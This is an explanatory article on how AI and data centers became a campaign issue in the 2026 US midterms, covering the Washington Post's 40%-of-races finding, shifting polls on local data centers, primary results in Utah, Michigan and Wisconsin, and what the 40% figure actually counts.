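# AI and data centers in the 2026 US midterm campaigns: the finding that candidates raised them in 40% of races

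## The August 2026 finding and the election it described

On 14 August 2026 the Washington Post published an analysis of the campaign websites of candidates in that year's US midterms. It found that candidates in 40% of the races listed artificial intelligence (AI) and data centers as an issue. Data centers are large buildings full of computers, and the newest and biggest train and run AI systems. The subject was new to American elections. Two years earlier few people had heard of a data center, as Levy noted in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026), a report for the Associated Press.

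*Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*, published by the technology site Gizmodo on 16 August, gave the other main results. AI had become an issue in 90% of states. AI and data centers appeared on more candidates' websites than cryptocurrency, Israel, manufacturing, or race and racism, and on slightly fewer than guns and gun violence. Ten days later, in the PBS NewsHour segment *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Desjardins and Anderson gave the number as "at least 45 states", which matches Gizmodo's 90%. They added that data centers made up by far the largest share of the AI policies that candidates discussed. Their guest, Clara Ence Morse, one of the Post reporters who led the analysis, said that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to bring up AI on their websites.

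Some of these entries were long. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had a section called "First, Do No Harm: AI Under Democracy", which listed many measures against harm and included proposals on who should control and own the technology. He also had a separate policy document on data centers.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. The body of Gizmodo's article says that candidates "list AI and data centers as issues on their websites", but the line under the headline has "a major issue in 40% of U.S. races", and the headline calls AI "more talked-about" than racism or Israel. Gizmodo may not have coined the stronger phrase, because the web address of the Post's own story contains "ai becomes major election issue". By 18 August, a Ukrainian site had left the websites out of its headline: InternetUA's *Загроза чи користь. ШІ став важливішим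 за расові питання та Ізраїль* (2026) said that AI had become more important than racial questions and Israel in US campaigns. That is a much bigger claim than the Post's count supports, because a campaign can easily add a paragraph to its website, and a subject can appear on many websites without changing any votes.

### The elections of November 2026

Midterms are the federal elections held in the middle of a president's four-year term. Every two years, voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and, because senators serve staggered six-year terms, about a third of the seats in the Senate, according to USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. The 2026 midterms took place on 3 November, during Donald Trump's second term. Thirty-five Senate seats were at stake, two of them in special elections. Republicans lost control of both chambers of Congress.

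On the same day as the congressional elections, 36 states elected governors and 46 elected state legislators, and voters in many places also chose attorneys general and local officials such as county commissioners. A race is the contest for a single office and includes everyone running for it, so the Post's 40% is a share of contests and doesn't directly measure the share of candidates.

Most candidates have to win two elections. In the primary, each party's voters choose its nominee, and in the general election in November, all eligible voters can choose among the candidates. Some states hold closed primaries, which admit only voters registered with the party. About one state in ten has a system that is neither open nor closed, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission. In some of these states, all the candidates appear on one ballot and the top two or four advance to November,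 even if they belong to the same party. Every state holds its primaries over the spring and summer, according to Democracy Works' *Primary Elections, Explained* (February 2026). The Post published its finding near the end of that season, when all but a few states had chosen their nominees.

Prices dominated the campaign. Inflation had surged, and the war with Iran that began on 28 February pushed up the cost of gasoline. This made data centers a stronger campaign issue, because many people already connected them with higher electric bills. *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes candidates combining affordability, data centers and electric rates into a single story.

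### What a data center is, and who approves one

For two decades, data centers rarely drew public attention, let alone became a campaign issue, as Fortune (2025) observed. They stored and processed information for websites, email and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). Then, in late 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and demand grew rapidly for generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request.

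This kind of AI needs far more computing than a website does, both to train a model and to run it. To train a model, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. This can keep thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so it helps to pack them close together. Once the model is in use, every answer requires further computation, so the need for chips grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so operators must also pay for cooling, and many cooling systems consume water.

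Levy reports that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on data centers in the United States in 2026. Project Jupiter, a complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico near the Mexican border, is priced at $165 billion. In Box Elder County, Utah, the proposed Stratos data center would cover about 40,000 acres, or more than 60 square miles, and might use 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Most projects are much smaller. In June, Allen and Baustin (2026) counted more than 200 data centers going up in dozens of competitive House districts in their POLITICO analysis, *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*.

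The United States already has between 3,000 and 4,500 working data centers, close to 40% of the world's total, and Virginia alone has more than 660, according to שמילוביץ (2026), in *יותר משמעותי מישראל*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Most were built quietly, with support from politicians of both parties. Civic groups have since revealed cases in which local officials signed confidentiality agreements with developers and then approved the projects over residents' opposition.

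The signers were local officials because local government has the first say. A data center needs land and permission to build on it, and in most of the country a city or county grants that permission. States issue permits for water wells, regulate the utilities that supply the power and decide whether a data center gets a tax exemption. A governor can sometimes go further. In New York, Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. The federal government has a smaller role in approving any particular building. The Trump administration has been helping companies connect data centers to power plants and high-voltage lines, and wants to turn Cold War uranium plants into sites for data centers and the power stations to supply them. But a member of Congress has no vote on a county's zoning. A candidate's promise to stop a data center is therefore much closer to the powers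 of a county commissioner or governor than to those of a House member.

The local permit also helps explain why a count of "AI and data centers" groups the two. Brookings argues that people who worry about AI taking jobs, or about a technology nobody asked them about, have very little influence over the companies that release it, but can influence whether their own town permits a data center. By this argument, some of the anger at data centers is anger at AI and the billionaires who sell it. That seems right but incomplete, since plenty of residents have complaints about the buildings that would apply whatever the computers inside were used for.

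### Why residents object

Electricity is the first concern for many of them. A utility that takes on a large new customer may have to build power plants and transmission lines, and it recovers the cost through rates that state regulators approve. Unless the regulators put that cost on the data center, households pay part of it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would increase their electricity rates, and only 14% would be willing to live close to one. Morse, the Post reporter, told PBS that some people saw their bills skyrocket when a data center went up near them. Such stories are more powerful in a campaign than as evidence, because fuel prices and grid repairs also raise bills.

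Morse put environmental worries, prominently including water, ahead of energy prices. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply millions of gallons to Project Jupiter. The group contends that the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public. Farmers and ranchers there are anxious about their water rights in a long drought, according to Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running as a Republican for the Doña Ana County commission. Her race was far from the national headlines, but it was for an office close to where such decisions are made.

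Developers' search for huge tracts of land has also created alliances. It has taken them deeper into rural America, putting conservative farming communities on the same side as left-leaning environmentalists. Both worry about shrinking farmland and pollution where food is grown. Neighbors complain of a constant hum and falling property values. People also object to how data centers are powered, because AI's demand for electricity has set off what Levy calls the biggest construction boom ever in gas-fired power plants. In Memphis, students spoke at a public meeting in April 2025 against a plan by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to run gas turbines at its data center.

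The last common grievance is tax breaks. Many states exempt data center projects from sales tax, and in Texas the exemption costs more than a billion dollars a year. Households with rising electric bills can easily resent a tax break for some of the richest companies in the world. An NPR report that MPR News (2026) carried in September found that Republican and Democratic advertisements made largely the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks and drive up electricity bills.

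How much the local concerns about data centers are justified depends on the place and the complaint, distinctions that candidates seldom make in their slogans. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, calls the concerns "some real, some overstated". Water use matters more for a project that draws on scarce desert groundwater than for one beside a river, and a state that makes data centers pay for their own power has addressed much of the worry about electricity bills.

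### What supporters offer in return

For years, leaders of both parties competed for data centers because they found the case for them persuasive. Six days after the Post's analysis, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described a bipartisan consensus that had enabled the AI buildout and was breaking.

The main argument for data centers is jobs and tax revenue. Trump, the industry's most prominent defender, said in August that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center he would "absolutely want it", because the jobs and the taxes were "enormous". He conceded that data centers needed some help with public relations. Building trades unions agree with him about the jobs. Their members work on many of the projects, and their national leaders report that membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. At packed council meetings, union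 members, rather than executives, often answer the complaints.

Desjardins and Anderson report that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than industry advocates claim. Building a data center takes a large crew, but running it takes far fewer people, so a town that counts the construction jobs will overestimate how many will last. A data center can also bring a county a lot of property tax revenue, but every exemption a state grants to attract it reduces the gain to the public as a whole.

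Supporters also appeal to competition with China. The Trump administration and several candidates for governor consider data centers critical to winning the AI race. The Washington Examiner's *As data centers sprout across the US, gubernatorial hopefuls look to ease* quotes Ty Masterson, a Republican running in Kansas, who stressed that race while taking credit for a law that stops data centers from shifting their electricity costs onto families. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, objected to moratoriums, which are temporary bans on approving or building data centers, because they tell businesses that a state is "not a place to invest capital". Brookings warns that a slowdown in construction could hurt the technology companies whose valuations account for much of the recent rise in the stock market, and with them the wider economy.

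These benefits go to the country or to shareholders, while one county bears the noise and the effects on wells. Masterson responded by attaching conditions, saying, "they build here on our terms, or they don't build here."

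## How data centers became a campaign subject, 2025 to mid-August 2026

At the start of 2025, most American voters had heard little or nothing about data center construction in their communities, and those with an opinion mostly approved of it. In a national poll of registered voters that March, 65% supported building data centers across the United States and 14% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). A smaller majority, 51%, supported building them in their own area, and 26% were opposed. Candidates had little to gain by raising the subject and rarely did so.

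### The first signs, autumn 2025

Only two states, Virginia and New Jersey, elected governors in November 2025. Georgia filled two seats on its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities and sets electricity rates. Goldman (2025), in *Huge AI data centers are turning local elections into fights*, treated the two governors' races as an early test of how data centers might affect the 2026 campaigns.

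In Virginia, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger wanted tech companies to pay a "fair share" of the cost of the electric grid. Her Republican opponent, Winsome Earle-Sears, supported more data centers and blamed Democrats' clean energy rules for rising costs. In New Jersey, the Democrat Mikie Sherrill backed a bill to make data centers help pay for grid modernization, while the Republican Jack Ciattarelli hoped to attract more data centers. New Jersey's electricity rates had risen by about 20% at the start of June because expected demand from data centers had pushed prices to new highs in the auctions that pay power producers to guarantee future supply. In Georgia, Peter Hubbard, one of two Democrats challenging Republican commissioners, told a local forum that data centers paid five cents for a kilowatt-hour and households paid 21.

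Spanberger, Sherrill, Hubbard and the other Georgia challenger, Alicia Johnson, all won. The day after the election, Goldman, in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025), called AI infrastructure a possible "sleeper issue" for the midterms, but noted that no exit polls yet showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. According to Semafor, environmental groups said that blaming data centers for higher bills had been decisive in Georgia. It may have been, but Democrats won in all three states, and Georgians with high electric bills had a reason to vote against the sitting commissioners whether or not data centers were to blame. In Prince William County, Virginia, the Republican and the Democrat running for a seat on the county board both wanted to block every new data center, so the result could not show how much voters cared about the issue.

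In autumn 2025, it wasn't obvious that AI would enter the campaign through data centers. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, correctly predicted that AI would become a politicized issue. But it discussed campaigns' own use of the technology and tech executives' closeness to the Trump administration, not data centers.

### Underdogs move first

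Several candidates date the change to the following weeks. Abdul El-Sayed, then one of three main candidates for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, told Semafor that in December he met a "level of ferocity and anger" about data centers that he hadn't seen from voters before. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, was running for the House in Michigan's 7th district. That month, a local Democrat asked him how to fight a data center in Lyon Township, and he realized it was the second such request. In Wisconsin, the state legislator Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist running for governor, kept hearing from rural voters who wanted to know how to stop a data center.

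On 8 January 2026, Hong announced a plan for AI that began with a pause on new data center construction. El-Sayed published his "terms of engagement" for data centers the same day, which he said was a coincidence. They set conditions on energy and hiring but did not include a pause.

The plans other Democrats published in February were mostly about AI itself. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* named four candidates who had made AI a leading issue in their campaigns. Mallory McMorrow, another Michigan Senate candidate, wanted to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Luke Bronin, running for the House in Connecticut, proposed retraining workers and using taxes to spread the wealth from AI. Evan Turnage in Mississippi focused on how government should regulate the technology. Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York, had the broadest plan of the four, which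 covered data centers as well as deepfakes, children's safety and the risks of the most advanced models.

Candidates who were behind had the most reason to try a new issue. *Underdog Democrats lean into data center concerns* (Cama, Davidson and Fertig, 2026) found that the most vocal candidates on data centers were often in crowded primaries or facing better-funded opponents. El-Sayed had 16% in a January poll, against 22% for McMorrow and 17% for Haley Stevens, a member of Congress. Jason Esteves, who released a data center platform in his run for governor of Georgia, had polled at 3% the previous October. Better-known Democrats had more to lose, because building trades unions and business groups wanted the projects to go ahead.

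The bet could easily have failed at that point. Cama and colleagues described data centers as "far from being a top-tier midterm subject". Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026) reported an early February survey by Impact Research of 1,500 likely voters across 62 congressional districts. Most were not hearing much about data centers, nationally or in their own communities. Yet by the end of the month Trump had promised in his State of the Union address to make major tech companies pay for new power plants.

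### The turn in opinion

The best-known measure of the change comes from Heatmap Pro, the data platform of the climate and energy news site Heatmap. It has asked registered voters the same question four times. Interviewers explain that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and artificial intelligence, then ask, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In August 2025, 43% said they would support it and 42% said they would oppose it. In February 2026, Heatmap reported 28% in support and 52% opposed among 2,091 voters. In the third poll, of 4,118 voters on 15–28 May, support was 21% and opposition 71%, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

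Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reported a 49-point swing in the nine months from August 2025 to May 2026. The swing is the change in net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed. Net support fell from +1 (43% in favor, 42% opposed) to −50 (21% in favor, 71% opposed), a drop of 51 points. Rounding could just about account for the two-point difference, since each of the four percentages may be off by up to half a point.

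A net swing sounds larger than the share of voters who moved, because it counts anyone who goes from support to opposition twice, once as a lost supporter and once as a new opponent. Opposition rose by 29 points between August and May. If 22 in every 100 voters had switched from support to opposition and another 7 had gone from undecided to opposed, that would produce the full 51-point swing. It would mean that 29 in 100 voters had changed their minds, rather than half the electorate, which is still a very fast shift for nine months.

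Embold Research, which conducts the surveys, interviewed 2,045 voters for the fourth poll on 8–13 August 2026, just before the Washington Post published its count. Three-quarters opposed a data center near their home, and more than six in ten of all respondents were strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Heatmap's editor described this as a move of 33 points in a year. That figure is the rise in opposition alone, from 42% to 75%, so it does not show a retreat from the earlier figure of 49.

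#### Why the polls disagree about the level

Gallup first asked about data centers on 2–18 March 2026, when 71% of respondents opposed building one in their area to support AI, 48% strongly, and 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants had never exceeded 63% in the 25 years Gallup had asked about them (Gallup, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026).

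Yet in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found only 49% opposed to new data centers in their area. In a January poll by Public First for Politico, just 28% of voters said they would oppose one within three miles of their home.

Much of the disagreement among the polls probably comes from their answer choices. Gallup gave people four choices, two in favor and two against, and only 3% declined to pick one. Annenberg and Public First let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and about a quarter did. Mentioning AI in the question seems to matter less. In April 2026 Change Research tested two descriptions of data centers, one that mentioned AI and one that didn't. Opposition to construction nationally was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and opposition to local construction barely differed.

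A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans opposed data centers at a given moment, and it is safer to compare a pollster's earlier and later results. Annenberg asked again between 16 June and 19 July, surveying 1,320 adult citizens with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Opposition had reached 61%, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Public First's July figure was 41%, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026). Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported a 21-point rise in opposition since December.

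| Poll | Earlier: support / oppose | Later: support / oppose | Rise in opposition | Net swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro, near home | 43 / 42 (Aug 2025) | 21 / 71 (May 2026) | 29 | 51 (published as 49) |
| Change Research, local area | 51 / 26 (Mar 2025) | about 25 / 65 (Apr 2026) | 39 | about 65 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, local area | 21 / 49 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 14 / 61 (Jun–Jul 2026) | 12 | 19 |
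| Public First for Politico, within 3 miles | 37 / 28 (Jan 2026) | 24 / 41 (Jul 2026) | 13 | 26 |
| Emerson College Polling | 33 / 42 (Dec 2025) | 27 / 63 (Jul 2026) | 21 | 27 |

All five moved in the same direction, but they cover different periods, and two are related because Embold Research is an arm of Change Research. The biggest swings are also measured from the earliest starting dates. Most of the change that Change Research recorded had happened by December 2025, when local opposition stood at 52%. Neither Hong nor El-Sayed had published a plan by then, so both were responding to a shift already under way.

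#### What people were turning against

Opinion on data centers was changing quickly, but opinion of AI itself barely moved between spring and summer. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, not statistically different from 42% in the spring. The share wanting more regulation stayed at about two-thirds. People who used AI often were more hopeful about it than people who never did, but just as likely to oppose a data center nearby.

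Electricity bills explain part of the shift. In August 2025, Heatmap Pro gave voters about a dozen possible reasons for rising power prices, and 28% put "a lot" of the blame on new data centers. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* reports that by May 2026 more than half did, making data centers the most blamed item on the list. Although prices had already risen 21% in the two years before ChatGPT appeared, the complaint had a real basis in some places. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects from 2024 in seven states that were built only to connect data centers to the grid. They cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95% of that went into charges that every customer pays.

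Only 8% of data center opponents in a June poll knew of one near their home, so few were reacting to a building they could see, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, called the backlash the fastest development he had seen in 15 years of polling the state. He told Pluribus News he thought opinion had changed so quickly because voters heard only one side. Data centers had very active opponents and almost no visible defenders, he said, and one-sided messages move opinion much more than an argument between two sides does.

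Opposition was broad as well as sudden. Majorities in both parties opposed local construction in Gallup's March survey, though 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. By May, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans told Heatmap Pro they would support a national moratorium. In state polls from the spring, opposition ranged from 47% in California and Georgia to 72% in Maine. These questions did not measure whether data centers would affect anyone's vote.

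### Construction in swing districts and a ban in California

By June, data centers were a hard subject to avoid in competitive House districts. Allen and Baustin used data from the industry tracker Data Center Map and found that data centers were planned or under construction in 40 of 69 such districts.

Politico's 40 is a number of districts, 58% of the 69, and is unrelated to the Washington Post's 40% of races. Politico counted where companies intended to build, while the Post counted what candidates had put on their websites. Candidates might never mention the data centers planned in their districts, or might write at length about AI with none nearby.

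The same month, voters in Monterey Park, a city of about 62,000 people near Los Angeles, approved a permanent citywide ban on data centers. Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban* described it as the first such ban in the country. The official count was 10,321 to 1,362, or 88.34% in favor, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another vote by residents can lift the ban.

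The Monterey Park result came from an actual vote rather than a poll, but the conditions favored the ban. An Australian company, HMC Capital, had proposed a large data center in the city, and residents had organized against it. The city imposed a moratorium in January and the company withdrew in April, so voters in June were not giving up a specific project that would bring jobs and tax revenue. The ballot question, which the city approved, also favored the ban because it gave only reasons to vote yes. It asked whether to prohibit data centers "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates.

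Lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed data center moratorium bills by early March. Maine's legislature passed one, but the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it. By August, Heatmap Pro had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities with restrictions or bans.

Candidates for higher office were more careful. In June, the Washington Post reported that few politicians were taking up the demand for a pause, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*. Most wanted data centers to pay for their own power. Even El-Sayed, whom Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed, declined to join Sanders in calling for a moratorium, because he feared leaving the decisions to people who wanted no limits.

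### Local officials lose their seats

The earliest election results of 2026 came from small places. In Stokes County, North Carolina, two county commissioners lost their primaries days after voting to rezone land for a large data center called Project Delta. In Edgecombe County, in the same state, a Vietnam veteran named David Batts warned commissioners who had approved a data center near his home, "We will primary you," and in March he beat a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four city council members who had supported a $6 billion data center, and two councilmembers in Independence lost after backing a tax break for another, according to *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026).

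Data centers are a convincing explanation for these defeats. The officials had voted on a particular project, their voters lived near it, and in Stokes County the election came almost immediately after the decision. But reporters naturally write about officials who approve a data center and lose, and there is no matching count of those who approved one and were comfortably reelected.

In larger contests that spring, critics of data centers often lost. With support from AI companies, Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Laurie Buckout, a Republican, won congressional primaries in North Carolina against candidates more critical of local projects. In Texas, the Republican agriculture commissioner, who wanted to restrict data centers on farmland, lost his nomination to a challenger the governor preferred. Heatmap's *Data Centers Are Already Dominating This Year's Elections* reports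 these results, but its headline was premature for contests above the county level. In Ohio, Casey Putsch, who campaigned loudly against data centers, lost the Republican nomination for governor to Vivek Ramaswamy in May.

These losses don't prove that voters were indifferent to data centers. A governor's endorsement is valuable in a Texas primary, and Putsch was unlikely to win from the start. But other factors could also explain the victories that followed over the summer.

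### Utah, 23 June

The most powerful politician to lose was J. Stuart Adams, the Republican president of the Utah Senate, who had held office since 2010. Stephanie Hollist, a lawyer, beat him in the primary on 23 June (KUER, *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, 2026). Adams chaired the state's Military Installation Development Authority, which had approved a special zoning agreement for the Stratos data center project in Box Elder County. Two Box Elder county commissioners lost the same day, and KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* attributed all three defeats partly to Stratos.

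Adams also faced opposition from Make Liberty Win, an outside political committee that sent voters flyers against him in a campaign that cost about $100,000, according to KSL's *Inside the $100K 'hardcore conservative' campaign to oust Utah's Senate president*. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years*, Hollist attributed the result more broadly to people feeling that nobody was listening to them, and said she had gone to every event that invited her. Two other Republican legislators, Dan McCay and Trevor Lee, lost that night to well-known challengers, which suggests a wider impatience with incumbents.

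Stratos could be both a cause and an example of that impatience. Still, Axios Salt Lake City (2026) warned that the statewide results were "more nuanced" than Adams's defeat suggested. Liban Mohamed, who had worked on data center sustainability at Meta, made data centers a priority in the Democratic contest for Utah's 1st congressional district. He lost the nomination to Ben McAdams, a former congressman who had raised far more money.

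### Michigan, 4 August

El-Sayed and Lawrence both won their primaries in Michigan, where Democrats had come to disagree among themselves over data centers. In June, Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, had appeared with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at the groundbreaking of a data center near Ann Arbor. Lawrence said even Whitmer's strong supporters complained to his campaign about it.

By the end, voters in the Senate race had a fairly clear choice on data centers. McMorrow had dropped out, and Stevens supported data centers as long as they paid their own way. El-Sayed had hardened his position and held a rally at the groundbreaking site, where he said officials should approve no more data centers until there were federal rules. He won narrowly, even though groups on Stevens's side spent far more.

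However, El-Sayed used data centers as an example in a larger argument about corporate power and money in politics. They were not the centerpiece of his campaign, as Keith (2026) pointed out in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. Someone who voted for El-Sayed because of health care or Israel was also voting for the candidate tougher on data centers, so the result does not show which issue motivated his voters. The margin was so small that almost any issue that helped him could have been decisive.

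The connection is stronger in Lawrence's case. Companies had proposed four data centers in his district since he entered the race, and his first television advertisement, in June, was about stopping them and showed a green field turning brown. He hadn't planned to campaign on the subject but took it up because voters kept asking about it. But he was also the left-wing candidate against two more moderate Democrats, who may have split the votes of people who preferred either of them to him.

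### Wisconsin, 11 August

Hong's campaign was the clearest test of a moratorium, because she had made it her signature proposal and her rivals had rejected it. When the moderator at one forum asked the candidates for governor whether they would pause data center construction, only Hong held up the "yes" side of her paddle. In July she led by 22 points in a poll by the pollster Semafor called Wisconsin's most respected. Supporters raised the subject themselves, and one told Keith that nobody wanted data centers and that Hong was "the only one who stands up against it".

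She lost narrowly to David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, on 11 August. The Post published its analysis three days later.

In the last weeks of the campaign, Crowley, who had suspended his candidacy, re-entered the race with the support of the outgoing governor, Tony Evers. Mandela Barnes, a former lieutenant governor, withdrew, which left fewer candidates to divide the vote against Hong. Hong was also outspent. Her campaign spent about $225,000 on advertising and Crowley's spent $800,000, while one outside group committed $3.4 million to advertisements criticizing her, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Some Democrats also doubted that a socialist could win in November.

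Hong's rivals had also moved closer to her on data centers. In the poll that gave her the big lead, 88% of Democrats thought the disadvantages of data centers outweighed the benefits. At a debate in July, all four of her opponents said they would end the tax incentives and require union labor on the projects. Crowley argued that a statewide ban would take the choice away from towns that wanted a data center. Kelda Roys, a state senator and another candidate, pointed out that Hong's moratorium bill had nine co-sponsors in the state assembly, while a rival bill to regulate data centers had 49. So a Democrat angry about data centers could vote for someone other than Hong and still expect the next governor to be stricter with the industry.

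## What the 40% figure counts

The Washington Post's analysis counts each race at most once. Hong's contest for governor of Wisconsin could add only one to the total, whether she alone had written about data centers on her website or all her rivals had too. The Michigan Senate race also counts once, though both McMorrow and El-Sayed had data center plans. McMorrow's was a page on her website called "Data Centers Done Right", which shared some demands with El-Sayed's plan, according to Sick of AI, a newsletter critical of the technology.

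Gizmodo reported that 40% of current races "involve candidates who list AI and data centers as issues". This most naturally means that a race counts if at least one of its candidates lists the subject. It could also mean that every candidate does, but then at least 40% of Republicans in two-party contests would have to list it, which is unlikely if Democrats were much more likely to raise AI, as Morse told PBS.

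### From races to candidates

The share of candidates who listed the subject is almost certainly smaller than 40%. How much smaller depends on the number of candidates in each race and how often rivals in the same race both listed it.

If every candidate has the same chance, p, of listing the subject, and each decides independently, the chance that all n candidates in a race leave it out is (1 − p)^n. The share of races in which at least one candidate lists it is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that share to be 40%, p must be about 23% if each race has two candidates, but only about 10% if each has five.

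Candidates do not decide independently whether to raise AI or data centers. A proposed data center gives everyone running in the district a reason to write about it, and candidates watch what their rivals publish. Entries therefore cluster in the same races, so it takes more of them to reach 40% of races. The party difference has the opposite effect, because if nearly all the entries belong to Democrats, few general election contests will have two, and almost every new entry will add a race to the count.

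If every race had two candidates, the share of candidates who raised these topics would range from 20%, if only one did so in each counted race, to 40%, if both did. The share could be below 20% if some races had more than two candidates.

| Candidates in each race | Lowest possible share of candidates | Share if candidates decide independently | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 40% |
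| 3 | 13% | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 40% |

If the Post looked mainly at party nominees, the true share of candidates is probably near the bottom of the 20–40% range. Gizmodo's figures for data centers are 84% for Democrats and 16% for Republicans. These appear to be each party's share of the candidates who discussed data centers, or about five Democrats for every Republican. If the same ratio held for the whole subject, and the two nominees in each race decided independently whether to raise it, about 35% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans would have had entries, or 21% of candidates overall.

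Two candidates per race is a fair assumption for November but not for the spring primaries. *Improving Accessibility to Campaign Information* (Pasricha, 2025) reports that CampaignView, a database that political scientists built from House candidates' websites, covers more than 5,200 major-party candidates from the 2018, 2020 and 2022 elections. The University of Iowa (2026) puts its coverage at 87% of major-party primary contenders, which implies roughly 6,000 people for 1,305 races, or between four and five per race.

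The number of candidates per race can change the result even if nobody edits a website. If each race has five candidates and each candidate has a one in ten chance of listing AI, about 41% of races will have at least one candidate who lists it. After the primaries leave two candidates per race, that share drops to 19%. Interest in AI appears to have halved, although the remaining candidates are as likely to list it as before.

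It therefore matters a great deal whether the Post included candidates who had already lost. Gizmodo's phrase "current races" suggests that the Post counted only candidates still running in mid-August, but neither Gizmodo nor the PBS interview confirms this.

### What the published accounts leave out

The Post may have explained its method fully to its own readers, but the outlets that spread the figure passed on very little of it. They do not say which offices the Post covered, how many candidates it included, when it collected the pages, or how it decided what belonged under "AI and data centers".

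The Post must have included House races or other offices as well as Senate and governors' races, assuming that the 40% figure and the count of 45 states come from the same entries. If candidates in 45 states listed the subject, at least 45 races must have counted toward the 40%, so the total must be about 112 races or more. The year's Senate and governors' races come to just 71.

If the figure covers the House, the Senate and governors, there would be 506 races, and candidates would have raised the subject in about 200 of them. With two candidates in each race, between 200 and 400 of the roughly 1,000 candidates would have been recorded as raising it. Including state legislatures would add thousands of races, many with only one candidate, so the same 40% would describe a very different group of people.

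The finding that AI had become an issue in 90% of states follows largely from the 40% figure, so it adds little separate evidence of national reach. The average state has almost nine House seats. If 40% of races had an entry and those races were scattered at random, a state with nine races would have a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. Only states with few races would often have none.

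Sorting the text by topic leaves the most room for error. A researcher could count only subjects that have their own heading, or search the full text for words such as "AI". People or a language model could instead read each page and assign topics. Counting headings would miss a promise about data centers in a section on electric bills, while a word search would include a passing remark that AI is changing the economy. Gizmodo wrote that candidates "list" the subject, while Desjardins and Anderson reported that candidates had "mentioned" AI. Taken literally, the verbs describe different tests, but journalists could easily use either for the same data.

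Researchers in earlier studies of campaign websites published details of how they collected their data. The Brookings Institution coded each candidate in the 2018 congressional primaries in several rounds, the second within a week of the primary. If a website had disappeared by the third round, the researchers used archived copies where they could. They used the official government page for incumbents without a campaign website, and a campaign Facebook page for candidates with neither, according to Brookings' *The 2018 Primaries Project appendix to candidates data*. CampaignView's creators collected pages by hand before each primary, with extensive searches and follow-ups, and worked with a team of undergraduates using a standardized system, according to University of Notre Dame's *Open-access database offers insights into U.S. congressional candidates*.

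There is no earlier Post figure to compare with the 40%. In late August 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, checked the websites of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates, senators in battleground states and candidates for open Senate seats. Its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) gave a red mark to any site that did not mention AI. But the group picked prominent contests and scored individual candidates, so its results cannot serve as a baseline for a share of all races. Candidates very likely wrote much more about AI in 2026 than in 2024, but the 40% does not measure the increase.

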